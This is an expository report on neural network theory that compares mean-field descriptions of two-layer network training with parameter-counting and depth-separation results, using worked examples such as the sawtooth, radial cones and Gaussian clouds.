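# Mean-field descriptions of neural network training, compared with counting neurons and layers

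## Two ways to describe a neural network

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function built from many copies of a simple unit, the neuron. Each neuron has a few adjustable numbers, called weights, which a computer sets by fitting examples. Theorists describe these networks in two ways. The older approach fixes an architecture and counts how many neurons it needs to compute a given function. The newer approach, which dates from 2018, treats a wide network as a probability distribution over the weights of its neurons, and training as a gradual movement of that distribution. The two approaches can lead to different conclusions about the same problem, because training may fail to find a function that a small network can compute.

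### A network with three neurons

A neuron receives a list of d numbers, x, multiplies each by a weight, adds a constant (the bias) and passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function σ, the activation function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, σ(t) = max(0, t), which returns zero for negative totals and leaves positive ones alone. Neurons that read the same inputs side by side form a layer. In the simplest network a single layer of neurons, the hidden layer, stands between input and output:

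$$f(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i\,\sigma(w_i\cdot x + b_i)$$

Here $w_i$ holds the d input weights of neuron i, $b_i$ is its bias, and $a_i$ is its output weight. The width N is the number of neurons.

Take one input (d = 1), three ReLU neurons, and the values (a, w, b) = (6, 1, 0), (−12, 1, −1/2) and (6, 1, −1). Written out in full, the network is

$$f(x) = \tfrac{1}{3}\left[\,6\,\sigma(x) - 12\,\sigma(x-\tfrac12) + 6\,\sigma(x-1)\right]$$

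For negative x, all three neurons return zero. Between 0 and 1/2, only the first contributes, and the output rises with slope 2. At 1/2 the second neuron adds −4 to the slope, so the output falls with slope −2. At 1 the third adds 2, and the output stays at zero from there on. The graph is a triangle of height 1. *Neural Networks* (Hanin, 2026), a primer for mathematicians, uses the same "hat function" as a first example, but with only two neurons, because it applies another ReLU to the output.

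The triangle network has nine parameters, three for each neuron. In general, a network of this kind with N neurons and d inputs has N(d + 2) parameters, so one with 10,000 neurons that reads a 784-pixel image has 7.86 million. Deeper networks pass the values of one hidden layer on to another. Depth, L, is the number of layers of weights here, so the triangle network has two layers, the input weights and the output weights. Hanin instead counts only hidden layers, and Sirignano and Spiliopoulos (2018), in *Mean Field Analysis of Neural Networks*, call this architecture a one-layer network.

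Training needs a measure of error, the loss. For n examples, each an input $x_j$ with a desired output $y_j$, a standard loss is the mean squared error,

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(f(x_j;\theta) - y_j\right)^2$$

where θ stands for all the parameters together. Gradient descent starts from random values of θ and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, θ ← θ − η∇𝓛(θ). The number η is the learning rate. Stochastic gradient descent, the version that practitioners use, estimates the direction from one example or a small batch at each step. Theorists often study gradient flow instead, in which the steps become infinitely small and θ follows the differential equation dθ/dt = −∇𝓛(θ). Chizat and Bach (2018), in *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models*, defend this as an idealization: ordinary descent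 methods approximate the flow, so its behavior should carry over to them.

### What a network can compute and what training finds

A two-layer ReLU network needs three neurons to compute the triangle function. With one-dimensional input, each neuron with a nonzero input weight bends the graph at one point, x = −b/w, so a network of width N has at most N bends. The triangle has three bends, so two neurons cannot compute it with any weights, unless one changes the architecture as Hanin does.

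Arguments of this kind do not cover training. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) places expressivity, the question of which functions a simple model can represent, among the earliest questions in machine learning theory. Its best-known result is the universal approximation theorem, which states that for almost any non-polynomial activation function, a wide enough two-layer network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired. The theorem does not specify how wide the network must be, which is what matters in practice. *Towards a Mathematical Understanding of Neural Network-Based Machine Learning* (E, Ma and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of classical methods such as piecewise polynomials. If the target is assumed only to have one derivative's worth of smoothness, these methods need on the order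 of 10^d parameters to reach an error of 0.1, which is impractical for d = 784. For a narrower class of functions, whose Fourier transforms decay fast enough, the statistician Andrew Barron proved in the 1990s that the squared error of the best two-layer network falls at least as fast as a constant divided by N in any dimension, though the constant may grow with d.

This report uses "parameter-counting view" for results on how many neurons or parameters a given architecture needs. The researchers who prove such results themselves speak of expressivity or approximation theory. Much of their recent interest is in depth separation, meaning proofs that a small deep network can express some function that no small shallower network can.

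The other question is where training takes a network's neurons. The fact that (6, 1, 0) and the two others produce a triangle does not show whether gradient descent, started from random weights, will reach them or something equally good. The loss is generally not a convex function of the weights, so it can have valleys that are not the deepest, and a method that only moves downhill can end in one. In *Trainability and Accuracy of Neural Networks*, Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden (2018) criticize universal approximation theorems for offering no guidance on how to optimize the parameters or on how the error left after training depends on the size of the network.

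Each hidden neuron computes a function σ(w·x + b), called a feature. Training can change the features themselves or only the output weights that combine them. Two networks with the same final loss may differ in whether their features changed, and when they do, they often also behave differently on new data.

### From a list of neurons to a distribution

The output of a two-layer network is a sum over its neurons, so it does not depend on their order. Swapping the first and third neurons of the triangle network, along with all their weights, leaves f unchanged. Three neurons can be ordered in six ways and ten neurons in more than three million, and every ordering of a given network's neurons produces the same function. A list of parameters therefore includes an ordering of the neurons that does not affect the output.

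To discard it, place a mass of 1/N at the point (a, w, b) that each neuron occupies. The result is a probability distribution ρ over possible neurons, and the network becomes an average over it:

$$f(x;\rho) = \int a\,\sigma(w\cdot x + b)\;\mathrm{d}\rho(a,w,b)$$

For the triangle, ρ puts one third of its mass on each of three points in a three-dimensional space. Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018), in *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks*, observe that the loss also depends on the neurons only through this distribution. They compare the neurons to gas particles, which can be described by a density alone when there are many of them.

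The formula no longer contains the width or the order of the neurons. If every neuron of the triangle network is duplicated, the new network has width six and 18 parameters, twice as many as before, but its distribution is the same. This also holds during training. A neuron's gradient depends on its own weights, and on the other neurons only through the error of the whole network. The two copies of each neuron therefore move together, and if the learning rate grows in proportion to N, they follow the path the single neuron would have taken in the smaller network. So the same description can cover networks of every width, and in an infinitely wide network ρ may be a smooth density. During training ρ obeys a partial differential equation called the distributional dynamics.

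Nothing so far guarantees that real networks of different widths end up with similar distributions. Sirignano and Spiliopoulos checked this on MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits. They trained networks with one hidden layer at several widths and plotted histograms of the output weights. The histograms at 10,000, 100,000 and 250,000 neurons were nearly identical. This result covers only one set of weights on one easy task, but it is what one would expect if the distribution were approaching a limit as width increases.

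### How far each weight moves

Whether the limit is interesting depends on the factor in front of the sum, which is decisive for training. The factor is irrelevant in the parameter-counting view, since replacing 1/N with 1/√N and dividing every output weight by √N gives the same function.

We call the factor s. The calculation below assumes that the inputs, desired outputs and random starting weights are all of order one, meaning that their typical size does not depend on N. It also assumes that the starting weights are independent with mean zero.

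1. The derivative of the output with respect to any one weight is about s. For the input weights, for example, it is $s\,a_i\,\sigma'(w_i\cdot x+b_i)\,x$.
2. The gradient of the loss is this derivative times the current error, which is of order one. In one unit of training time, each weight therefore moves by about ηs.
3. That movement changes the output by derivative times distance, about ηs² for each neuron. Gradient descent pushes every weight in the direction that reduces the error, so the N contributions add up instead of canceling, and the output changes by about Nηs².
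4. Useful training has to change the output by order one. This forces η to be about 1/(Ns²), and each weight then moves by about ηs = 1/(Ns).

With s = 1/N, the learning rate has to be proportional to N, and each weight moves by an amount of order one however wide the network is. With s = 1/√N, the learning rate stays fixed and each weight moves by about 1/√N. For a network of 10,000 neurons the typical sizes are these:

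| | s = 1/N | s = 1/√N |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 10,000 | 1 |
| Output before training | 0.01 | 1 |
| Movement of each weight | 1 | 0.01 |
| Each neuron's share of the change in output | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Total change in output | 1 | 1 |

In the right-hand column, the weights hardly move, yet the output changes as much as it does on the left because the small changes are coordinated. Ten thousand contributions of 0.0001 add up to 1 when they all have the same sign. With random signs, they would mostly cancel and leave about 0.01.

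Choosing 1/√N keeps the network's initial output at order one. At the start of training, the N terms in the sum have random signs, so the sum has a typical size of √N, and dividing by √N offsets this. With 1/N, the initial output shrinks toward zero as the network widens, but this is harmless because training can still make it grow.

Hanin makes the same estimate and concludes that the hidden values and the output both change by order one only when s = 1/N and the learning rate is proportional to N. In the 2018 papers, Chizat and Bach get the same effect by multiplying the gradient by the number of neurons, while Sirignano and Spiliopoulos get it by holding the learning rate fixed and counting N steps as one unit of time.

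Infinite width with s = 1/N is the mean-field limit. Infinite width with s = 1/√N leads to the lazy regime, a name that comes from Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*. Their definition compares the network with its linearization, the straight-line approximation around the starting weights $\theta_0$:

$$f_{\mathrm{lin}}(x;\theta) = f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0)$$

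Early in training, the network and its linearized model always behave alike. Training is lazy if they stay close until it stops. The linearized model is an ordinary linear regression whose features, the derivatives $\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)$, are fixed before training starts. These features affect training only through the inner product they assign to each pair of inputs, known as the neural tangent kernel, so the lazy regime is also called the kernel regime. Training is far easier to analyze in this regime, but feature learning is ruled out. As Simon and colleagues note, definitions of feature learning differ, but all of them require at least that the hidden neurons' values on a given input change during training, and in the lazy limit they do not. By the estimate above, input and output weights both move by about 1/√N in this limit, so it is imprecise to say, as some sources do, that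 only the output weights move noticeably.

Laziness comes from the scale of a model's output rather than from width itself. Chizat and colleagues show that almost any model becomes lazy if its output starts near zero and is multiplied by a large enough constant. Their criterion for two-layer networks is that training must become lazy whenever Ns grows without bound, which agrees with a movement of 1/(Ns) per weight and makes s = 1/N the borderline case. Simon and colleagues reproduce one of Chizat and colleagues' experiments by training a network of only 200 neurons to imitate a ReLU network with three neurons on two-dimensional inputs. The larger network's output carries the factor α/N. At α = 0.1 its input weights grow and gather around the directions of the three target neurons. At α = 30 the input weights of the same network barely move, although the loss still falls. Chizat and colleagues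 also found that convolutional networks, the standard type for images at the time, performed worse when trained lazily, and they doubt that laziness explains the success of neural networks on hard problems.

### Two theories called "mean field"

Four groups independently derived the mean-field limit of two-layer networks in the spring of 2018: Mei and colleagues in April, and Chizat and Bach, Sirignano and Spiliopoulos, and Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden in May. The name comes from physics, where a mean-field theory replaces the many separate forces on a particle with one average force. The network's output corresponds to that average force because it is an average over all the neurons, and each neuron's movement depends on the others only through it.

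"Mean-field theory" is also the name of an earlier line of work on how signals travel through deep networks with random weights, before any training. A leading example is Poole and colleagues' *Exponential Expressivity in Deep Neural Networks through Transient Chaos* (2016). This theory averages over the random weights of a layer and tracks the typical size and similarity of signals from one layer to the next. It helps in choosing starting weights that keep signals from dying out or exploding, but it does not describe how training then changes those weights. Huang and Deng (2026) write in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* that the research frontier has since moved from such static properties toward the dynamics of feature learning. *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, a 2026 forum post, was written by someone who had read up on the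 theory of training but missed the signal-propagation work altogether, probably because of the shared name.

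## What counting neurons shows about depth: the sawtooth and the ball

The strongest results of the parameter-counting view are depth separations. The best-known ones concern a sawtooth on the interval from 0 to 1 and a cone whose base is a ball in d dimensions.

### Folding an interval

The triangle from the previous section rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x runs from 0 to 1. On that interval its third neuron never switches on, so two neurons are enough:

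$$T(x) = 2\,\sigma(x) - 4\,\sigma(x-\tfrac12)$$

Telgarsky (2016), in *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, repeatedly applies this function, the tent map, to its own output. T maps each half of the interval onto the whole interval, the left half forwards and the right half backwards, so T(T(x)) traces the triangle twice. It equals 0 at 0, 1 at 1/4, 0 at 1/2, 1 at 3/4 and 0 at 1, so it has two teeth and four straight pieces. Each further application doubles the number of teeth and pieces, so k applications give 2^k pieces, each with slope 2^k or −2^k.

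A network can carry this out with k hidden layers of two neurons each. The weighted sum that completes one application of T needs no extra neurons, because the next layer's neurons take weighted sums of their inputs anyway. For k = 10, a network with 20 neurons and 60 parameters produces 1,024 pieces.

With one hidden layer, N neurons give at most N bends, and so at most N + 1 pieces. The same sawtooth therefore takes at least 1,023 neurons, with 3,069 parameters. Telgarsky's earlier and shorter paper, *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* (2015), traces the difference to how piecewise linear functions combine. Adding a function with p pieces to one with q pieces gives at most p + q pieces, while feeding one into the other can give pq.

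Intermediate depths are possible too, since one hidden layer can perform several folds at once if it is wide enough. A layer of 32 neurons can apply T five times, for example, and two such layers apply it ten times. For k = 10 this construction gives:

| Hidden layers | Neurons in each | Neurons in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 32 | 64 |
| 5 | 4 | 20 |
| 10 | 2 | 20 |

Most of the saving comes with the second hidden layer. With h hidden layers, the construction uses about h·2^(k/h) neurons, which is exponential in k for any fixed h. The sawtooth therefore separates networks whose depth grows with k from networks of fixed depth, but it does not separate depth 3 from depth 4, for example, in the same way. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (Krishnan and Mossel, 2026) proves a similar trade-off for a family of functions of n bits. A network of constant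 width and depth n + 1 computes these functions exactly, and any network of width w and depth L that does so must have w^L at least of order 2^n.

### Why getting close is no easier

Exact agreement is a harsh standard, and a shallow network might still come close. Telgarsky rules this out by counting crossings.

Draw a horizontal line at height 1/2. The sawtooth with k = 10 crosses it once on each of its 1,024 pieces. The crossings cut the interval into 1,025 stretches, on which the sawtooth lies alternately below and above the line. A network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons has at most 101 pieces, so it crosses the line at most 101 times and has at most 102 stretches of its own. While the network stays on one side, the sawtooth keeps alternating, and the network is on the wrong side about half the time. By Telgarsky's lemma, the share of the sawtooth's stretches on which the network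 is on the wrong side throughout is at least

$$\frac12\left(1-\frac{2\cdot 102}{1025}\right)\approx 0.40$$

On each of these stretches, the network's error is at least the distance between the sawtooth and the line. Adding up the areas gives an average error of at least 0.10 over the whole interval. For comparison, a network that always outputs 1/2 has an average error of 0.25. The bound stays above zero until the shallow network has about 510 neurons, half the number it needs to match the sawtooth exactly.

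Telgarsky's general theorem extends the same argument to comparison networks with more layers. For every k there is a ReLU network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 neurons that differs by at least 1/64 on average from every network with at most k layers and 2^k neurons. The theorem also covers several other kinds of unit. Because its constants are loose, k must be at least 13 before it guarantees that the shallower network needs more neurons than the deep one. At k = 13, the deep network has 6,603 neurons in 4,402 layers, and a network with at most 13 layers needs more than 8,192 neurons to get within an average difference of 1/64.

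The sawtooth is also very steep, with a slope of 1,024 at k = 10, which raises the question of what to count. Nakhleh and Nowak (2026), in *Deep Neural Variation Spaces*, measure a network by the size of its weights instead of the number of its neurons. For ReLU networks, their measure amounts to multiplying the absolute weights along each route from input to output and adding up the results. If one ignores the biases, each application of T multiplies this total by 2 + 4 = 6, so the ten-layer sawtooth has a total of 6^10, or about 60 million. The version with one hidden layer has a total of about 2.1 million, so the shallow network is smaller by this measure.

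Nakhleh and Nowak prove that for functions of one variable, extra depth never lowers this weight-based measure by more than a constant factor. So the sawtooth is evidence for depth only if we count neurons and ignore the size of the weights. This matters for the comparison with the mean-field description, which has no neuron count and has to measure complexity another way.

### A cone over a ball

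The other function takes d inputs:

$$g(x) = \max(0,\; 1-\lVert x\rVert)$$

where ‖x‖ is the ordinary length of x. The function equals 1 at the origin, falls with slope 1 to zero at the surface of the unit ball and stays at zero outside. It is radial, meaning that it depends on x only through its length.

A network of depth 3 can approximate radial functions efficiently. Groups of neurons in the first hidden layer approximate each square in the squared length s = x₁² + … + x_d². The second hidden layer then approximates a function of s, here max(0, 1 − √s). The total width is polynomial in d and in the inverse of the error.

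A depth-2 network cannot use this approach. Each neuron's output varies in one direction and is constant in the d − 1 directions perpendicular to it, whereas a radial function varies equally in all directions. Eldan and Shamir (2015), in *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks*, were the first to turn this intuition into an exponential lower bound on width. Their function is approximately radial and consists of about d² thin, signed shells at distances of order √d from the origin. A depth-3 network of width proportional to d^(19/4) can express it, but every depth-2 network narrower than ce^(cd) has a mean squared error of at least c, where c is a fixed positive constant. The lower bound holds however large the depth-2 network's weights are, and for practically every activation function in use.

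### The Fourier argument

The Fourier transform describes a function as a combination of waves, each with a direction and a frequency. A neuron's output varies only along its weight vector w, so all its waves run in that direction. In frequency space, these waves lie on a single line through the origin. The waves of a depth-2 network of width N therefore lie on at most N such lines.

The mean squared error also depends on the distribution of the inputs, and Eldan and Shamir choose one that keeps this picture intact. Its density is φ², where

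$$\varphi(x)=\left(\frac{R_d}{\lVert x\rVert}\right)^{d/2} J_{d/2}\!\left(2\pi R_d\lVert x\rVert\right)$$

Here J is a Bessel function, a kind of decaying wave, and R_d is the radius of a d-dimensional ball of volume 1. The Fourier transform of φ equals 1 inside that ball and 0 outside.

1. The mean squared error between the network f and the target g is ∫(f − g)²φ², which is the plain squared distance between fφ and gφ. The Fourier transform preserves such distances, so one can compare the two transforms instead.
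2. Multiplying by φ smears every frequency over a ball. The N lines of the network thicken into N tubes with sharp walls, and the transform of fφ is zero outside them.
3. The target times φ is still radial, so its waves spread evenly over all directions.
4. On a sphere far from the origin, N tubes cover a fraction of the surface no larger than about Ne^(−d). If the target has much of its weight at high frequencies, a network with fewer than exponentially many neurons misses nearly all of that weight.

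The sharp walls make φ decay slowly. The probability that an input is longer than r falls only like 1/r, so the average length of an input is infinite. For Gaussian inputs, by contrast, lengths far above √d are extremely rare. The oscillations in Eldan and Shamir's target supply the high frequencies that the last step requires.

### How accurate is accurate enough?

*Depth Separations in Neural Networks* (Safran, Eldan and Shamir, 2019) uses a reduction to prove a lower bound for the cone, which does not oscillate. Subtracting a cone of radius r from one of slightly larger radius r + δ, then dividing by δ, gives a plateau of height 1 with a steep edge. This is close to the indicator of a ball, the function that equals 1 inside the ball and 0 outside. A depth-2 network that approximates the cone well would therefore give a depth-2 network of twice the width for the ball indicator. Earlier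 work by Safran and Shamir had shown that no depth-2 network of less than exponential width gets within order 1/d² of the indicator.

Dividing by δ magnifies errors, so the cone has to be approximated much more precisely. The final bound applies to depth-2 networks whose root-mean-square error, for inputs from a heavy-tailed distribution, is at most 1/(c₂d⁶), where d⁶ is a trillion at d = 100. These networks need a width of at least c₃e^(c₄d), which grows faster than any polynomial in d.

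Such precision is rarely of practical interest, and at ordinary precision the exponential gap disappears. In the same paper, Safran, Eldan and Shamir show that a depth-2 network can approximate any radial function of slope at most 1 everywhere on the unit ball, to within any fixed error ε, with width

$$\exp\!\left(O\!\left(\varepsilon^{-9}\log(d/\varepsilon)\right)\right)$$

For fixed ε this is a polynomial in d, so the dimension alone cannot make radial functions hard. It is useless in practice, since at ε = 0.1 the polynomial's degree is on the order of a billion. Safran, Eldan and Shamir expect that a better proof would lower the exponent 9 but not remove the exponential dependence on 1/ε.

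The construction starts from neurons exp(w·x) whose weight vectors w are distributed uniformly on the unit sphere. Their average is exactly radial because no direction is special. In any dimension, the average of about 36/ε² randomly sampled neurons is within ε of this radial function. Combining copies at different scales gives powers of ‖x‖², from which any smooth enough radial function can be built. A population of neurons can therefore be symmetric even though each neuron varies along only one direction, so considering neurons one at a time is misleading here.

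Venturi, Jelassi and colleagues (2021), in *Depth separation beyond radial functions*, extend the Fourier lower bound to functions that are not radial, again using fast oscillation and heavy-tailed inputs. They also show that this kind of separation requires both the oscillation and the heavy tails. On a domain of fixed radius, a depth-2 network of polynomial width can match, to a fixed accuracy, any deep network whose weights stay bounded as d grows.

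### A separation at constant accuracy

These results left open whether depth 3 could have an exponential advantage over depth 2 when slope, domain and error are all fixed. Safran, Reichman and Valiant (2024) proved that it can in *Depth Separations in Neural Networks*. Their function has bounded slope, its inputs lie in the unit ball, and no depth-2 network gets below an error of 0.05 unless its width or its weights are exponential in d. A depth-3 network reaches any error ε > 0 with size and weights polynomial in d and 1/ε. This is consistent with the theorem of Venturi and colleagues, which does not allow the deep network's weights to grow with d.

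The function, inner product modulo 2, comes from the theory of Boolean circuits. It takes two strings of bits, counts the positions where both have a 1, and outputs 1 if the count is odd and 0 if it is even. For 1101 and 1011 the count is 2, so the output is 0. Complexity theorists had long known that threshold circuits of depth 2, which are networks of all-or-nothing neurons, cannot compute this function exactly with polynomial size and weights.

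Safran, Reichman and Valiant use a randomization argument to get from exact computation to approximation. Suppose a small depth-2 network were right on most inputs. One could then randomly scramble any input without changing the correct answer, and combine the network's outputs over many scrambled versions. The result would still be a depth-2 network, but it would be right on every input, which contradicts the circuit bound.

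The inputs in this construction cluster around exponentially many separate points, and some such clustering seems unavoidable. As Safran, Reichman and Valiant note, Hsu and colleagues had shown that depth-2 networks of polynomial width can approximate every function of bounded slope to any fixed accuracy when the inputs are uniformly distributed on a cube.

*Depth Separation for Neural Networks under Gaussian Measure* (Bortolotto, Ganacim and Oliveira, 2026) replaces the heavy-tailed distribution with the standard Gaussian. The target is sin(4π√d‖x‖²). At a small fixed error and with weights of order d, depth 2 needs a width of at least order 2^(d/4)/d², while depth 3 needs about d^(7/2). The theorems have been checked with the proof assistant Lean. The input distribution is now an ordinary one, but the target oscillates very quickly, with about 280 full oscillations over one standard deviation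 of ‖x‖² at d = 100.

For a decade, no exponential separation was known between two fixed depths when the shallower one was 3 or more. *Every Layer Counts* (Safran, 2026) proves one for every pair of neighboring depths. For each k ≥ 2, there is a function with slope at most 1 that a network of depth k + 1 and width of order d⁴ computes exactly. Any depth-k network of width up to 2^d/(2d(k − 1)) has a squared error of at least 1/24, however large its weights. However, all the inputs lie at an exponentially large distance from the origin. Rescaling them to a fixed radius would make the function exponentially steep, like the sawtooth.

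Safran also explains why this condition will be hard to remove. Vardi and Shamir had already shown that a separation from depth 4 or more with well-behaved functions and inputs would settle questions about threshold circuits that have been open for decades.

| Result | Hard function | Inputs | Weights of shallower network | Error that needs exponential width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eldan and Shamir | Radial, oscillating | Heavy-tailed | Unlimited | Constant |
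| Safran, Eldan and Shamir | Cone, slope 1 | Heavy-tailed | Unlimited | Order d⁻⁶ |
| Safran, Reichman and Valiant | Inner product mod 2, bounded slope | Clustered, in unit ball | At most exponential | 0.05 |
| Bortolotto and colleagues | Radial, oscillating | Gaussian | Order d | Small constant |
| Safran | One for each depth, slope 1 | Exponentially far out | Unlimited | 1/24 (squared) |

Each result in the table lacks a strength that another has. Together, they show that extra depth can save exponentially many neurons, but not that it does so for the functions and data people care about.

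### Parameters, layers and sample size

Counting parameters also gives a classical answer to how many examples a network needs. Suppose the network classifies inputs as yes or no, according to whether its output exceeds a threshold. Its VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set of points on which it can produce every possible pattern of answers as its weights vary. Once the examples outnumber the VC dimension by a sufficient factor, the network's error on the examples is close to its error on new data for all settings of the weights at once, however training picks among them.

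For ReLU networks with W parameters and L layers, *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (2017) gives

$$c\,WL\log(W/L) \;<\; \text{VC dimension} \;<\; C\,WL\log W$$

with constants c and C that do not depend on the network. Unless a network is almost as deep as its number of parameters, the VC dimension is therefore of order WL log W.

With k = 20, the deep sawtooth network has 120 parameters in 21 layers and produces about a million pieces. It can assign alternating labels to a million evenly spaced points, which no small shallow network can do. But the largest set of points it can label arbitrarily has size WL log W, up to a constant factor, which is only about 12,000 here. Depth lets the network compute a few extremely complicated functions, but not complicated functions in general. Telgarsky makes the same point with random labels.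 Given enough points, every setting of the weights in such a network mislabels at least a quarter of them.

The bound is much less informative for wide networks. The previous section's example, with 10,000 neurons and 784-pixel input images, has W = 7.86 million and L = 2, so WL log W is about 250 million. MNIST has only 60,000 training images, so the theory gives no guarantee. Duplicating every neuron roughly doubles the bound but leaves the distribution of neurons unchanged. At infinite width, the bound is infinite, so estimates of how many samples such networks need must come from other arguments, including ones about which functions training favors.

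### Good weights exist, but does training find them?

The lower bounds on width carry over to training, since no algorithm can find weights that do not exist, but the upper bounds do not. The survey *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (Mukherjee and Talukdar, 2026) explicitly leaves optimization aside.

The upper bounds show that suitable weights exist, but there is reason to doubt that training would find them. Safran, Eldan and Shamir point to evidence that gradient-based methods struggle with the rapidly oscillating functions that most of these proofs rely on. Safran, Reichman and Valiant note that in some known separations, the property that prevents a shallow network from approximating the function may also prevent a deep one from learning it. The ball is a more hopeful case. According to *Optimization-Based Separations for Neural Networks* (2021), Safran and Shamir found in experiments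 that depth-3 networks learned ball indicators better than depth-2 networks with many more weights. Proving that gradient descent learns such functions requires an analysis of how the neurons move during training.

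## Two Gaussian clouds with the same centre: training as the movement of a distribution

A ball indicator sorts inputs by their distance from the origin. In their first worked example, Mei and colleagues set almost the same task, but with inputs that lie well away from the boundary, and follow the neurons through training. Half of the inputs have the label y = +1 and come from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation 1 + Δ in every direction, and the other half have the label −1 and come from a Gaussian with standard deviation 1 − Δ. Both distributions are centred at the origin.

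With Δ = 0.8 and d = 40, inputs from the wide cloud have a typical length of about 11.4 and inputs from the narrow one about 1.3. Lengths vary so little that a threshold at 4 makes almost no mistakes. Any flat boundary mislabels at least about 30% of the inputs, because half of the wide cloud always lies on the wrong side of the center. Solving the task therefore takes a population of neurons rather than a single one.

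The network is an average of N neurons without biases or output weights,

$$f(x)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \sigma(w_i\cdot x)$$

so a neuron is simply its weight vector w, a point in d-dimensional space. The activation function σ(t) stays at −2.5 up to t = 0.5, rises in a straight line to 7.5 at t = 1.5 and stays there. If the weight vectors point in all directions, a long input pushes many neurons past the threshold and a short input pushes few. The average over neurons then measures the length of the input.

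### One term for each neuron and one for each pair

Mei and colleagues use each training example only once. On average, each step therefore lowers the expected squared error over all possible inputs, rather than the error on a fixed list. Expanding the square (y − f(x))² and averaging gives

$$R = 1+\frac{2}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N V(w_i)+\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j=1}^N U(w_i,w_j)$$

$$V(w)=-\mathbb{E}\left[y\,\sigma(w\cdot x)\right],\qquad U(w,w')=\mathbb{E}\left[\sigma(w\cdot x)\,\sigma(w'\cdot x)\right]$$

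where 𝔼 stands for the average over inputs and labels. The leading 1 is the average of y², which is also the loss of a network that always outputs zero. V(w) is low when the neuron's output tends to agree with the label. U(w, w′) is high when two neurons respond alike, so the loss penalizes duplication. Montanari (2018), in *One lecture on two-layer neural networks*, takes the comparison with a gas further: the loss is its energy, V is an external landscape in which every particle sits, and U is a force between pairs that is repulsive on average.

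Both sums are averages over neurons, so in terms of the distribution ρ of the weight vectors the loss is

$$R(\rho)=1+2\int V(w)\,\mathrm{d}\rho(w)+\iint U(w,w')\,\mathrm{d}\rho(w)\,\mathrm{d}\rho(w')$$

Allowing arbitrary distributions changes the best achievable loss very little, by at most a constant divided by N.

### From one neuron's velocity to an equation for the density

1. The gradient of R with respect to $w_i$ is 2/N times ∇V(w_i) + (1/N)Σ_j ∇U(w_i, w_j), where ∇ acts on the first argument of U. With a learning rate of N/2, the factor in front disappears.
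2. The remaining expression is the slope of a single function of w, evaluated at the neuron's position:

$$\Psi(w;\rho)=V(w)+\int U(w,w')\,\mathrm{d}\rho(w')=-\mathbb{E}\left[(y-f(x;\rho))\,\sigma(w\cdot x)\right]$$

3. Each neuron therefore moves with velocity $\mathrm{d}w_i/\mathrm{d}t=-\nabla\Psi(w_i;\rho)$.

The second form of Ψ follows from substituting the definitions of V and U. It contains the network's current error, y − f, multiplied by the neuron's output. A neuron moves so that its output agrees better with this error. The other neurons affect its movement only through f.

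Stochastic gradient descent follows this velocity only approximately. Each step uses one example, so the movement is random, but Montanari calculates that its mean, given everything before it, is −∇Ψ. When the steps are small, the randomness largely averages out.

The last step goes from single neurons to their density. Take a short interval from r to r + h on a line along which neurons drift with velocity v. The share of neurons inside changes only when neurons cross one of the two ends. The inflow at r is ρv at that point and the outflow at r + h is ρv there, so the density inside changes at the rate −∂(ρv)/∂r. In several dimensions the same bookkeeping gives the continuity equation, familiar from fluid flow, and inserting v = −∇Ψ yields the distributional dynamics:

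$$\partial_t\rho_t(w)=\nabla\cdot\left(\rho_t(w)\,\nabla\Psi(w;\rho_t)\right)$$

The left side is the rate at which the density of neurons at w changes. On the right side, ρ_t∇Ψ is the current of neurons with its sign reversed, and the divergence ∇· measures how much more of a current leaves a small region than enters it. Mei and colleagues' version has an extra factor for learning rates that change over time. The width N no longer appears in the equation.

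At any moment, each neuron moves downhill on the landscape Ψ, and the other neurons affect it only through Ψ. Because Ψ depends on ρ, the distribution of all the neurons, it changes as they move. This dependence makes the equation nonlinear and hard to solve in general.

The mean-field description is exact for gradient flow at every width. *On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models* (2026) cites an earlier proof that the N point masses of a finite network follow the same law as a smooth density. The only approximations come from the finite, noisy steps of real training and from replacing a particular set of N random starting points with the distribution they were drawn from.

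### Steepest descent when movement has a price

A small step of ordinary gradient descent on a function F, from the point x, can also be written as a compromise. The new point z minimizes

$$F(z)+\frac{1}{2\tau}\lVert z-x\rVert^2$$

where τ is the length of the time step. The first term favors a lower loss and the second charges for distance. Montanari uses this form because it works for any kind of object for which one can define a distance, including probability distributions.

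The Wasserstein distance W₂ is the distance that fits neural network training. It is the square root of the smallest average squared distance that mass must travel to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose two neurons sit at 0 and 1 on a line, and the target positions are 1 and 2. If each neuron moves by 1, the average squared distance is 1. If the first moves to 2 and the second stays, the average is 2. The smaller average is 1, so W₂ = √1 = 1.

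With this distance, one time step of training approximately solves

$$\rho_{t+\tau}\approx\arg\min_\rho\left\{R(\rho)+\frac{1}{\tau}W_2(\rho,\rho_t)^2\right\}$$

If each neuron moves by a small displacement δ_i, the loss changes by about (2/N)Σ∇Ψ(w_i)·δ_i, and the distance term adds (1/N)Σ‖δ_i‖²/τ. Each neuron's share of the total depends only on its own displacement and is smallest at δ_i = −τ∇Ψ(w_i), which is the velocity found above times τ. Training is therefore a Wasserstein gradient flow, which is steepest descent for a distribution when the size of a change is measured by the distance over which mass moves. Richard Jordan, David Kinderlehrer and Felix Otto developed this view in 1998 for particles that diffuse in a fixed landscape, which corresponds to the case without the pair term U.

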